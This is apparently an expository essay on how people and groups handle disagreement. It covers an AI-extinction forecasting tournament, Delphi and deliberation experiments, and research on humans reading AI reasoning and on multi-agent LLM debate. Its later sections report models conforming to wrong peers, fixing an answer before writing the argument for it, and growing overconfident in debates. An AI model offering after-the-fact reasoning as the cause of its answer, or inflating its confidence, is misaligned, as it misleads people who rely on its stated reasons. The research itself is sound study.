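Blake and Yael are 22.7 percentage points apart. If METR reaches this conclusion, the gap will grow to about 30.3 points, and otherwise it will shrink to 19.2. Rosenberg and colleagues combine the pair's estimates of METR's conclusion into a single chance of about 22.2%, so the expected gap is:

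0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7

That is only about one point less than now, or a reduction of 5.35% on the logarithmic scale that Rosenberg and colleagues use to measure disagreement. Blake and Yael would move in the same direction, as in parallel updating, but Yael would move much further. Most of the expected convergence would come from Yael growing less worried if years pass without the warning sign.

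Mathematics limits how far a sceptic can expect to move. A person's forecast today should equal the average of the forecasts they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Yael's does:

0.315 × 30.5% + 0.685 × 19.4% ≈ 22.9%

So someone at 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of later rising to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

But Alice's forecast is also low, and she and Bob still have a nearly perfect crux, so the weak result suggests that the participants' dispute isn't mainly about what will happen by 2030. The median concerned participant did think METR's conclusion more likely than the median sceptic did (25% compared with 1%), but learning the outcome would leave most of the gap between the groups' forecasts for 2100. Participants considered each question separately, though, and several surprises together might change their forecasts much more. They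 may also have missed better questions.

### Different time horizons

The groups' expectations for the distant future explain more of their disagreement. Both thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But the sceptics' median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045.

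The sceptics gave several reasons for the delay. They expected some important tasks to keep needing humans, as has happened with self-driving cars. They thought AI would take longer to learn physical skills than mental ones. They also thought society might choose not to deploy a powerful system widely.

The organisers also asked about a broader set of harms from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the human population and a severe drop in well-being.

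| Period | Sceptics' median | Concerned median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| None of these harms by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

The sceptics put the chance of serious harm over a thousand years at 30%, and the concerned participants put it at 40%. These estimates are close partly because the question included harms less severe than extinction. When the organisers asked only whether AI would intentionally wipe out humanity by 2100, the median answer was 0.02% among the sceptics and 12% among the concerned participants.

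### Long arguments and trusted people

The groups also disagreed about how much a long argument can prove. Suppose extinction requires five things to happen, each with a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all five is about 3%. The same calculation gives survival a chance of about 3% if survival is the outcome that requires five such things. Both sides can agree on the arithmetic and still disagree about which outcome requires so many things to happen.

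Rosenberg and colleagues found that concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while sceptics wanted real demonstrations. Sceptics also tended to start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often driven others extinct. Differences like these resemble different priors, which Aumann's theorem assumes people do not have.

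A person's trust in theory may result from their position rather than cause it. One commenter on the institute's summary pointed out that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, because the historical record favours the other side. Another asked whether the concerned group also trusts theoretical arguments on other subjects. The institute lists this as a question for future research.

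Both groups also said they would change their estimates substantially if people like themselves changed their minds. For the concerned group, the most informative question that would be answered by 2030 was whether at least three of five named AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would halve their estimates of the risk. If they did, the concerned group's median estimate would drop to 6%. Seven of the nine sceptics who considered this question wouldn't change their estimates at all. The sceptics' most informative question was whether the median superforecaster's estimate of the chance of extinction would rise to at least 5%.

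Rosenberg and colleagues think there is probably a better reason for this than group loyalty. If people whose reasoning you trust change their minds, they have probably learned something surprising. One sceptic, called Gus in the study, said that the alignment researchers seemed to think very differently, so a change in their views might not be a good reason to follow them. The study can't distinguish loyalty from trust in other people's reasoning.

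### How the early forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers, which the institute reviews in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Four of the questions were about progress in AI. Three of these concerned AI scores on standard tests of mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading comprehension (QuALITY). The fourth was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Experts had predicted 2030 and superforecasters 2035, but AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

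| What happened | Probability experts had given it | Probability superforecasters had given it |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the experts came closer, giving each outcome more than twice the probability that the superforecasters did. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

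The correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero, so the superforecasters' errors about AI don't show that the experts are right about extinction.

The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Combining forecasts still helped after four months of shared reasoning, perhaps because participants still disagreed so much. No group forecast without discussion, so it is impossible to say whether the median would have been even more accurate without it.

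### Was it a mistake to hold firm?

Christensen holds that people who regard each other as equals should move towards each other's opinions. How far they should move depends heavily on the rule they use. The groups started with medians of 0.1% and 25%. The midpoint is about 12.5%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives about 1.8%. Multiplying the two opinions, as Pettigrew and Weisberg recommend, gives 0.03%, which is lower than either opinion because that rule treats 50% as neutral and counts each low forecast as evidence against a catastrophe. The sceptics' median at the end of the project was 0.12%, far below both 12.5% and 1.8%.

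So the sceptics needed a reason not to treat their opponents as equals on this question. They had one if long arguments about the future are like the ones Scott Alexander read about ancient history, which sounded equally convincing whether right or wrong.

A commenter on the institute's summary thought the concerned group should have changed its estimate. The commenter wrote that an argument's failure to persuade intelligent people chosen for their good predictions is a strong sign that it isn't good enough. The commenter also suspected that AI safety researchers have more to lose by changing their minds, because their work matters enormously if they are right. Superforecasters would lose little by raising their estimate to 2% or 3%. But the evidence for superforecasters' skill comes mostly from political questions resolved within two years, so it gives the concerned group only a weak reason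 to defer to them about 2100.

Neither group's firmness is therefore proof of bias. But after eight weeks of discussion, the groups had much of the same evidence, and their figures of 20% and 0.12% still differed by a factor of more than 160. Unless the same evidence can justify both figures, at least one group was weighing it badly.

Sceptics whose low forecasts depend on AI advancing slowly should raise them after the Olympiad result. Those who rely mainly on the difficulty of killing every human being have much less reason to do so. The median sceptic expected to raise their forecast only from 0.10% to 0.12% if AI solved novel mathematics problems by 2030.

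## What groups should exchange: numbers, summaries or full reasons

The forecasters who argued about extinction shared nearly everything they had, including essays, forum posts and hours of conversation. Groups can share much less and can control when members see it. Most experiments on these choices use questions with a numerical answer, such as the height of a building, so researchers can measure how much each person changed their estimate and whether the change made it more accurate.

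### The Delphi method

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, devised the Delphi method in the 1950s to get forecasts from experts without holding a meeting. Suppose a health ministry asks ten specialists when robots will assist in half of all operations. Each privately writes down a year. A facilitator sends everyone the median and the range containing the middle half of the answers. In the classical version, the facilitator also asks anyone outside that range to explain their answer, and shares the explanations anonymously. The specialists then answer again. After a few rounds, the facilitator takes the mean or median of the final answers as the panel's forecast.

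Nobody in a Delphi panel knows who said what, so a senior or stubborn specialist has less chance to dominate, and people can change their minds without losing face. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, counted the studies that tested Delphi's accuracy against other methods. Delphi panels were more accurate than ordinary meetings in five studies, less accurate in one and tied in one. Compared with the average of estimates from people who never interacted, Delphi was more accurate in 12 comparisons, less accurate in two and tied in two.

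Some of this success may come from answering more than once. When researchers included a control group that answered again without feedback, the feedback seemed useless or even harmful. Rowe and Wright blame the kind of feedback these studies used, which was usually just a mean or median. A specialist who said 2045 and hears that the median is 2035 learns that others disagree with her, but not whether they know about a new surgical robot.

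### What rationales add to the numbers

In a 1974 experiment by Best, panels that received both averages and reasons made more accurate judgments than panels that received only averages. In a 1996 experiment by Rowe and Wright, some people simply answered again, some saw the panel's means and medians, and some saw other people's reasons but no averages. Those who read reasons improved most. They changed their forecasts less often than the others, but when they did, they tended to move towards the right answer. The other two groups made bigger changes, which didn't tend to make their forecasts more accurate.

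Bolger, Stranieri and colleagues (2011) ask in *Does the Delphi process lead to increased accuracy in group-based judgmental forecasts* whether Delphi makes forecasts more accurate or simply brings forecasters into agreement. Reading each other's rationales could have either effect on forecasters.

Someone who knows a subject well will tend to write a good rationale and make a good forecast, whether or not anybody reads the rationale. The rationale makes the panel more accurate only if other members recognise that it is good and are willing to change their forecasts. Bolger and Wright (2011), in *Improving the Delphi process*, think panellists give too little weight to other people's views, much as the partners in Chennai did with each other's draws. They still consider detailed reasoning the best clue to the truth, and they suggest ways to involve panellists more, so that they evaluate every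 opinion properly.

Reasons can also make people's changes of mind much more likely to be improvements and still have little effect on the panel, if few people change. Suppose 100 people see only a median, and 60 change their forecasts, 31 for the better and 29 for the worse. Another 100 people read reasons, and only 15 change, 11 for the better and four for the worse. The share of changes that are improvements rises from about half to almost three-quarters, but the net gain rises only from two people in 100 to seven, a difference that a small study could easily miss.

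Panellists' existing knowledge probably matters too. In 1971, Marvin Jolson and Gerald Rossow ran separate Delphi panels of computing staff and naval personnel. Both panels became more accurate over successive rounds on questions from their own fields and less accurate on other questions. Rowe and Wright regard this as only slight evidence, but it fits the idea that feedback helps people who can judge it.

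### Discussion or numbers alone

*The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy* (Gürçay, Mellers and Baron, 2014) tested the effect of a brief conversation, which Delphi panellists never have. Students at the University of Pennsylvania answered 16 questions, such as the height of the world's tallest building. Some then had 90 seconds to chat online in groups of eight to ten, with everyone's first estimates and confidence ratings on screen, before privately giving a second estimate. Others answered twice without any contact.

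Students who had a discussion improved on 12 of the 16 questions, while those who worked alone didn't reliably improve on any. One question was about the height of the tallest building, which was 2,723 feet. Among students in discussion groups who earned money for their own accuracy, the typical error on this question fell from 1,723 feet to 1,148. Among those who worked alone, it fell only from 1,770 to 1,673.

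Gürçay and colleagues suggest that Lorenz's groups in Zurich, who saw only numbers, might have done better if they had also exchanged reasons. Their own experiment can't confirm this, because the students in it saw numbers and chatted at the same time. In a group of nine, ninety seconds of chat also leaves only about ten seconds per person. The model they offer to explain the improvement doesn't involve reasons. It predicts a person's second estimate by blending the first one with the group's median, giving more weight to the first estimate if the person was confident. If that is what happened, seeing the table of estimates would have been enough to produce the improvement.

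In *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020) compared discussion with exchanging only numbers. They randomly assigned 4,000 people to groups of 20. Half of the groups discussed a question in a chatroom for three minutes, and the rest spent the same time exchanging only numbers over several rounds. The group's average moved closer to the truth in 54% of the discussion groups and 45% of the groups that exchanged numbers, and neither figure is clearly different from the 50% expected by chance.

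Whether discussion helped or hurt depended on the first estimates. Suppose five people guess 40, 50, 60, 70 and 280, so their average is 100. One of them then talks more than the rest and pulls the average slightly towards her own guess. If the truth is 80, four of the five people would pull the average towards it, but if the truth is 120, only the person who said 280 would. So when talkative people are no more accurate than others, the chance that discussion helps is roughly the share of people whose guesses lie on the same side of the average as the truth.

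The results fitted this prediction. Discussion improved the average in 69% of the groups where most people started on the truth's side, and in 40% of the groups where most started on the other side. In groups that exchanged only numbers, the side where most people started hardly mattered. Becker and colleagues also found that discussion was more likely to improve the average when the person who sent the most messages had started on the truth's side. The people who talked most were hardly more accurate than the rest.

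Exchanging numbers has a steadier effect because it gives persuasive or talkative people less scope to sway everyone else. But steadiness is of little use if the usual effect is close to zero, as it was here. A group also usually can't tell whether its average is too high or too low. If there are a few enormous guesses, though, they may have pulled the average too high, as on the question about murders in Switzerland, and discussion is then a reasonable choice.

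### Many small discussions

If one talkative person can mislead a group of 20, a large crowd could split into small groups and average the groups' answers. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) tested this with 5,180 people at a live event. A speaker asked eight questions, including the height of the Eiffel Tower, and gave everyone 20 seconds to answer each. People then formed groups of five and had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the questions. Finally, they answered all eight again on their own.

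The researchers had complete data from 280 groups, or 1,400 people. The average of four groups' answers had 49% less error than the average of all 1,400 first estimates.

It may seem odd that 20 people could beat 1,400. The average of n independent estimates has an expected squared error of:

(shared bias)² + variance / n

With 1,400 people, the second term almost vanishes, so nearly all of the remaining error is a shared bias that adding another thousand people wouldn't remove. Four group answers leave much more random error, so they can be more accurate only if discussion has reduced the bias. Navajas and colleagues found that the groups' agreed answers were less biased than the averages of their members' first estimates. A second attempt alone explains very little of the improvement, because the crowd's error fell by less than 3% on questions the groups hadn't discussed.

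Discussion also made estimates within each group more alike, which fits the worry about shared errors, but it made the groups differ more from each other. Averaging the final estimates of people from different groups gave an error 26% lower than averaging those of the same number of people from fewer groups. A crowd can therefore benefit from discussion and keep much of its independence, provided the groups don't talk to each other.

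The researchers tried to reproduce the groups' accuracy with seven rules for combining the first estimates, such as taking the median or following the most confident person, but none did as well. In a laboratory repeat with 100 people, participants rated how well six descriptions matched what their group had done. "We shared arguments and reasoned together" was rated highest, at 7.7 out of 10. Participants may have overstated how much they reasoned together, and they also gave fairly high ratings to following whoever sounded confident.

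Members of the same team later recorded what groups said. In *Collective problem decomposition drives the wisdom of deliberative crowds* (2025), Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues put 500 people into chatrooms in groups of four. Some groups compared their first guesses and combined them. Others broke the question into parts that were easier to estimate, a technique associated with the physicist Enrico Fermi.

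Suppose four people guess that the Eiffel Tower is 100, 200, 500 and 800 metres high. They could drop the two extremes and average the others, which gives 350. Or they could ignore their guesses and reason that the tower is about as tall as a 100-storey building, with storeys of about 3.5 metres:

100 × 3.5 = 350 metres

The true height is 324 metres, so both methods work well here, but the second lets people question each part. Someone who has lived in a tower block might know that its storeys are nearer 3 metres. Mistakes in the parts may also cancel, but not always. A group that settled on 120 storeys would get 360 metres if it took each storey to be 3 metres high, and 480 if it took each to be 4.

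Groups that relied more on decomposition made smaller errors, although the correlation was weak (−0.20). They hadn't started with better estimates. To test whether the method itself helped, the researchers randomly assigned 60 new groups to watch a short video with instructions either to break the problem into parts or to share their first estimates and combine them however they liked. The groups told to break the problem into parts were more accurate, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Stafford, in *The wisdom of deliberative crowds*, points out that 30 groups in each condition is too few for a well-powered study, so the size of this advantage is uncertain.

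In a third experiment, 80 people used decomposition in groups and 80 used it alone, typing out their calculations. Both improved, but people in groups improved more. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues see this as evidence that reasoning together has an added benefit. It may, but a group member who adopts the agreed answer also gets the ordinary benefit of combining four people's knowledge. Comparing the groups with averages of four people who had each worked alone would separate the two effects.

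### Reading an AI's reasoning

People increasingly get reasons from AI systems as well as from each other. Many language models write out long reasoning before they answer, and companies can show users all of it, a summary or none of it. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) tested these options with 559 people in the United States. Each person solved ten problems in the style of the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI. In one problem, they had to pick which of five statements most nearly parallels Voltaire's remark that common sense is not so common. The researchers chose problems on which the AI alone would score only five out of ten, so people had good reason to check its answers.

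| What people saw | Average score out of 10 | Score they thought they had | Average confidence in each answer, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer only | 6.18 | 7.92 | 81 |
| Full reasoning, with the answer behind a button | 5.46 | 7.91 | 81 |
| A summary of the reasoning, with the answer | 6.11 | 8.07 | 83 |

People who saw the AI's full reasoning solved fewer problems than the others but were just as confident. A summary made no clear difference to accuracy or confidence. People trusted the AI more when they saw a summary or the full reasoning than when they saw only its answers. In every condition, people were only about five or six points more confident when they were right than when they were wrong.

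The lower scores may be due to a difference between models rather than the length of the reasoning. The full reasoning came from gpt-oss-20b, a smaller OpenAI model, while GPT-5 produced the answers and summaries in the other two conditions. The researchers matched the models' scores on the ten problems, but one model's mistakes may still have been more persuasive than the other's. The comparison between the summary and the answer alone avoids this problem because GPT-5 produced both.

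Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, got a more favourable result for full reasoning. They showed people an AI's answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam and asked whether each answer was right. Half of the answers were right. The participants had finished secondary school, so they could follow some of the science, but the researchers expected the problems to be too hard for them to solve. The percentages of wrong answers accepted can be calculated from the other figures in the study.

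| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Arguments for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 60% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, full reasoning made people accept many more right answers and hardly any more wrong ones, so the paper's conclusion that it persuades people without informing them seems too strong. The only explanations that clearly reduced acceptance of wrong answers were those that gave arguments on both sides. Each condition had just 25 people, though, so differences of a few points could be chance.

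The two studies' results may differ because the participants had different tasks. The LSAT participants could often solve the problems themselves, and they beat the AI in all three conditions. A long, fluent argument for a wrong answer could distract them from their own better reasoning. Most of the people who judged the engineering answers had little reasoning of their own to be distracted from.

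### When to share, and how much

In all of the estimation experiments above, people gave an answer before they saw anyone else's. None of the experiments had a comparison group that saw other people's answers first, so they can't show how much answering first helped. But answering first takes little effort, and it leaves a record of independent answers that a group can compare with the revised ones.

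Fernandes and colleagues recommend that AI systems ask users for their own reasoning before revealing anything, though they didn't test such a prompt. The button in their full-reasoning condition was meant to encourage people to form a tentative answer, yet that group did worst. Only 21% of its members said they worked out an answer first and then compared it with the AI's reasoning, while 35% mainly took the AI's answer. People who are given time to think evidently don't always use it, so it seems safer to make them write an answer down.

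The case for anonymity is that it protects people with unpopular views. Wright and Rowe conclude in *Group-based judgmental forecasting* that people are most likely to be right to change their minds when their group is diverse and protects minority opinion. But a few people can still dominate an anonymous group. The members of Becker and colleagues' chatrooms were anonymous strangers, and the talkative ones still swayed the others. Delphi limits this by collecting one answer and one rationale from each person. Anonymity is also a drawback for readers who can't judge an argument themselves, because they may need to know whom to trust.

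Researchers have also compared Delphi with the nominal group technique, in which people give private estimates, discuss them aloud and then give private estimates again. Rowe and Wright cite two studies in which the nominal group technique was more accurate, three that found no notable difference and one in which Delphi did better. These results don't show that either method is better, so a group might as well choose the one that is easier to organise.

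Written rationales take time to read, and a large panel produces many of them. *Delphi with feedback of rationales* (Belton, Wright and colleagues, 2021) tested whether this overloads people. Its 252 participants made ten short-term forecasts and saw answers and rationales from what appeared to be a panel of 7 to 19 members. On average, people in larger panels didn't find the task more demanding. The one exception was in panels of 19, where people who saw varied arguments rated their workload about seven points higher on a 100-point scale than people who saw the same arguments reworded.

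This is reassuring about short rationales, but participants had little to read. Even the varied sets contained only three different arguments for each side, which the larger panels repeated. Nineteen people's full reasoning would be much more to read. The study also didn't measure accuracy. *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (Bolger, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) examined whether people's forecasts improved, and found that panel size affected how often people changed their minds but not how much they changed for the better. A group therefore has little reason to collect more rationales just to increase their number.

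Adding rounds also brings diminishing returns. Robert Erffmeyer and his colleagues found in 1986 that the quality of Delphi estimates rose until the fourth round and then stopped rising. In an earlier study by Klaus Brockhoff, accuracy peaked in the third round and then fell. Rowe and Wright suggest that three rounds are generally enough, partly because some panellists drop out each round.

Summaries save readers effort. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people rated an AI's full reasoning as harder to understand and more mentally demanding than a summary of it. Some of the LSAT participants who received full reasoning asked the AI to shorten it. But a summary can leave out the step that contains the mistake. In the restaurant example, the summary "I added the tip and divided by five" did this. A sensible default is to circulate a short summary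 of the main evidence on both sides and keep the full reasoning available for anyone who wants to check a step.

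## What moves an AI agent: a peer's answer or its reasoning

A person can't unread a rationale, so it is hard to find out what the rationale added to the answer. Researchers studying AI agents can run the same agent again from the same starting point and show it something different. They can also edit a peer's message to see which part influenced the agent.

### One round of debate

Suppose three copies of one language model answer a multiple-choice question, and two choose B while one chooses D. Identical copies can disagree because a model produces text with some randomness.

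The program that runs the debate now writes a new prompt for each copy, containing the question, that copy's own first response and the responses of the other two. The copy that chose D reads two arguments for B, writes new reasoning and answers again. The other two each read one argument for B and one for D, then do the same. All three revise at the same time, which completes one round. After the last round, the majority's answer becomes the group's answer.

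An agent's only record of the debate is in its prompt, so researchers can delete its earlier answer or tell it that a peer's response was its own.

### What reasons add to answers

In Hao and colleagues' experiment, the five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test that covers subjects from law to physics. The copies disagreed on about a fifth of the questions. On 1,040 of those, each copy answered again after reflecting alone, after seeing its peers' answers, and after seeing both their answers and their full reasoning, which gave 5,200 cases to compare. The last column of the table shows the number of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

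| Condition | Answers changed (disputed questions) | Agents right (disputed questions) | Majority right (all questions) | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | – | 36.9% | 76.22% | 3,500 |
| Reflection | 37.0% | 42.2% | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| Peers' answers only | 46.9% | 44.5% | 77.18% | 4,522 |
| Peers' answers and full reasoning | 50.6% | 45.9% | 77.35% | 7,019 |

Hao and colleagues had agents reconsider their answers without seeing anything from their peers, and more than a third of the answers changed. This reflection accounted for 5.3 of the 9 points by which individual accuracy rose. Seeing the peers' answers added 2.3 points, and seeing their reasoning added 1.4. Without the reflection control, the researchers would have credited all 9 points to debate.

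The control is sensitive to prompt wording. In a side test on graduate-level science questions, agents changed 8.8% of their answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider.

Full reasoning produced about 190 more right answers than reflection among the 5,200, but the majority vote was no more accurate. Each method produced a correct majority on 107 questions where the other didn't, so both got 77.35% of all questions right. Full reasoning used 57% more tokens. Most of its extra right answers probably came on questions where the majority was right with both methods or wrong with both.

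In 487 cases, an agent kept its answer after reflecting and after seeing its peers' answers, but adopted a peer's answer once it saw the reasoning. These are the clearest examples of reasoning changing an agent's answer. The agent went from wrong to right in 146 of them, from right to wrong in 166, and from one wrong answer to another in 175. The difference between 146 and 166 could easily be due to chance, so reasoning was about as likely to mislead these agents as to correct them. Seeing only the answers led to slightly better results. Of the 960 agents that kept their answer after reflecting but adopted a peer's answer on seeing it, 349 went from wrong to right and 295 went from right to wrong.

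A peer can correct an agent only if the peer is right. In 1,811 cases an agent began with a wrong answer and kept it after reflecting, and in almost half of these no peer had the right answer. To test how much this matters, Hao and colleagues showed agents that had started out wrong four peer answers without any reasoning, and varied how many were right. With no right peer, 5.6% of the agents reached the right answer. One right peer raised this to 14%, two to 61% and three to 89%. GPT-4o evidently responds to how many peers give an answer, unlike the people who ignored a majority of 45 to 5 on the Linda puzzle.

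Seeing peers' reasoning had the most effect on agents whose answer no peer shared, and made them more likely to switch whether they were right or wrong. Those with the right answer adopted a wrong one 68% of the time after seeing bare answers and 96% of the time after seeing the reasoning too. Those with a wrong answer and at least one right peer switched to the right answer 60% of the time without reasoning and 76% with it. When three of the four peers agreed with the agent, reasoning made little difference. In Trouche and colleagues' first puzzle experiment, by contrast, people who had the right answer never gave it up for a bad argument, although their problems were much easier to check than the agents'.

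### Plausible arguments for wrong answers

To test how much an argument's content matters, Hao and colleagues had a single peer recommend a wrong answer in four ways. The peer gave the bare answer, insisted that it was correct, added generic text that resembled reasoning but never addressed the problem, or gave a plausible wrong argument that GPT-5.4 had written for that question. They also tried the same material on two newer models.

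| What the peer sent | GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| Answer, with a claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Answer, with generic text | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| Answer, with a plausible wrong argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

These percentages would be far too high for ordinary debates, because Hao and colleagues deliberately picked 500 cases from 100 questions on which GPT-4o had seemed prone to give up a right answer after reading its peers' reasoning. They also told each agent in the prompt that its first answer had been right, which was true of GPT-4o in only 253 cases.

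Comparisons within a column are more informative. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer more often even when the accompanying text was empty. DeepSeek-V4-Flash adopted it less often in that case, so it apparently responded to the content. But plausible arguments misled all three models more than generic text did. These arguments were also about 100 tokens longer, which may explain part of the difference.

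Telling agents to think independently produced no detectable gain in accuracy when Hao and colleagues tried it on the 20% of cases where an agent seemed most likely to adopt a peer's answer. Harmful switches fell by 1.4 percentage points, but helpful ones fell by 2.1. The researchers could predict fairly well which agents would follow their peers, but not whether following would help.

*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) distinguishes between judging each peer's claim on its merits and refusing to change an answer. Experiments in which the peers are always wrong can't measure this difference, because an agent that never changes its answer gets a perfect score.

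### Taking a peer's message apart

In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) measured changes in the probability that an agent gives to each possible answer, including changes too small to make it switch answers. They used three small models, Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, and 2,400 questions about knowledge, values and safety. Three copies of one model debated each question. Researchers can read the probabilities because the models' developers have published the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves.

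Suppose an agent first answered X and a peer answered Y. Batra and colleagues stop the agent once it has read the peer's message, make it answer immediately, and calculate its adoption margin:

log p(Y) − log p(X)

The margin is negative when the agent gives its own answer a higher probability than the peer's, zero when the two are equally probable, and positive when the peer's is more probable. If the agent gives its own answer, X, a probability of 80% and the peer's answer, Y, a probability of 10%, the margin is log(0.1/0.8), or about −2.1. Each one-point increase in the margin multiplies the odds of Y against X by about 2.7.

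The researchers then edited the messages. On Qwen, messages that contained only the peers' final answers raised the margin by 0.59, compared with no messages at all. Messages that contained the reasoning without the final-answer line raised it by 1.31. The share carried by reasoning was therefore:

1.31 / (0.59 + 1.31) ≈ 69%

In the example above, the answer alone would move the odds of Y against X from 1:8 to about 1:4.4. The reasoning alone would move them to about 1:2.2, and the full message to nearly even.

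On Gemma, reasoning accounted for 60% of the effect. For Llama, Batra and colleagues report a share only for questions about values, where it was 66%. All these figures may overstate what reasons contribute by themselves, since a peer's reasoning usually reveals its answer even without the final line that states it.

Hao and colleagues' results seem to point the other way. Seeing peers' answers raised the share of changed answers by 9.9 points compared with reflection, and adding the reasoning raised it by only another 3.7. But they counted only changed answers, and an agent's preference can shift a lot without changing its answer. Their agents also saw answers from four peers instead of two, so the answers alone revealed more about what the group thought.

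### When the decision comes before the argument

Batra and colleagues also tested how early agents settled on a new answer when they changed their minds. They cut off each agent's written reasoning at various points and forced the agent to answer. The table shows the share of changes in which the agent already chose its eventual new answer before writing any reasoning.

| | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
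|---|---|---|---|
| After reading peers | 65.4% | 52.4% | 48.5% |
| After reflection | 22.3% | 35.4% | 12.6% |

So in roughly half to two-thirds of the changes that followed a debate, the new answer was already fixed before the agent wrote its argument for it. The next agent to read that argument may take it for the reason the answer changed. Part of the gap between the rows probably arises because changes during reflection depend more on chance turns in the writing, which an early reading can't predict. The amount of text doesn't seem to matter, since the gap remained when Qwen answered after a neutral sentence repeated many times.

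Written reasoning can still overturn a first reaction. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested 12 models with public weights by showing them seven peers who all gave the same wrong answer. Models that had to answer immediately switched from their own answer to the peers' 13.3% of the time, compared with 6.7% for those that reasoned first.

An agent's response also depends on whether a text is labelled as its own or a peer's. Batra and colleagues swapped the labels on two responses, so that a peer's text appeared as the agent's own earlier opinion. This raised the margin in favour of that text by between 0.75 and 1.30, which roughly doubles the odds at the low end and nearly quadruples them at the high end. Moving the text to another place in the prompt had almost no effect.

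Some clues about the source, such as its record on similar questions, deserve this kind of weight. A stated record of good or poor answers affected all three models more than whether the source was a professor or an ordinary member of the public. A professor with a poor record had less influence than a source with no description. But Soffer and colleagues found that a meaningless label also affects models. Models assigned to "Group Blue" followed a wrong majority 16.4% of the time if its members were also blue and 4.2% if they were green. Most of this difference disappeared when the models reasoned before answering.

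### Agreement on wrong answers

Debate improved group accuracy only slightly in Batra and colleagues' experiment. With Qwen and Gemma, the majority answer after three rounds of debate was right about 1.2 percentage points more often than a vote on the first answers. With Llama the gain was 0.5 points, which could be chance.

Wrong unanimity, in which every member gives the same incorrect answer, was 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common after debate than after the same number of rounds of reflection in all three models. The largest difference was on Llama, where it occurred on 11.8% of questions after reflection and 19.2% after debate.

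Debate mostly strengthened whatever view the group already favoured. When a group began split two to one and ended unanimous, it settled on the original majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases. On Qwen and Gemma, the original majority's answer prevailed about equally often in groups that ended up right and groups that ended up wrong. If the arguments had helped agents spot mistakes, wrong majorities should have lost more often than right ones.

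The researchers ran a quarter of the questions for twelve rounds. On questions where the agents initially disagreed, between 94% and 99% of the debating groups were unanimous by the end, compared with about 36% of the groups that only reflected. By the formula for effective voters, three debating agents were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent ones, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for three reflecting agents.

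This is strong evidence that debate makes errors more alike, but it doesn't show that sharing reasoning is the cause, because no group in the experiment exchanged only answers over several rounds. Among the students in Zurich who saw one another's estimates, the estimates also became much more alike, though the students read no arguments.

### Two debaters who both expect to win

Other AI agents fail in the opposite way, by growing more confident as they meet opposition. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) tested ten models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in debates on six policy proposals. Each model argued an assigned side in an opening speech, a rebuttal and a final speech, and gave a private estimate of its chance of winning after each one.

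The two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning should add up to 100%, and so average 50%, whichever side has the better case. In 60 debates between different models, the average was 72.9% after the opening speeches and 83.3% after the final ones. In 61.7% of these debates, both sides ended up at least 75% confident of winning.

| Debate | Average confidence after opening | Average confidence at the end |
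|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% |
| Identical copies | 64.1% | 75.2% |
| Identical copies, told that their chance was exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% |

The debates between identical copies rule out the explanation that each model correctly thought itself the better debater. Opposing arguments may not have caused the rise in confidence, though. Each model stated its confidence just after writing its own speech and before seeing its opponent's speech for that round. No comparison group wrote three speeches without an opponent, so the models' own arguments may have raised their confidence.

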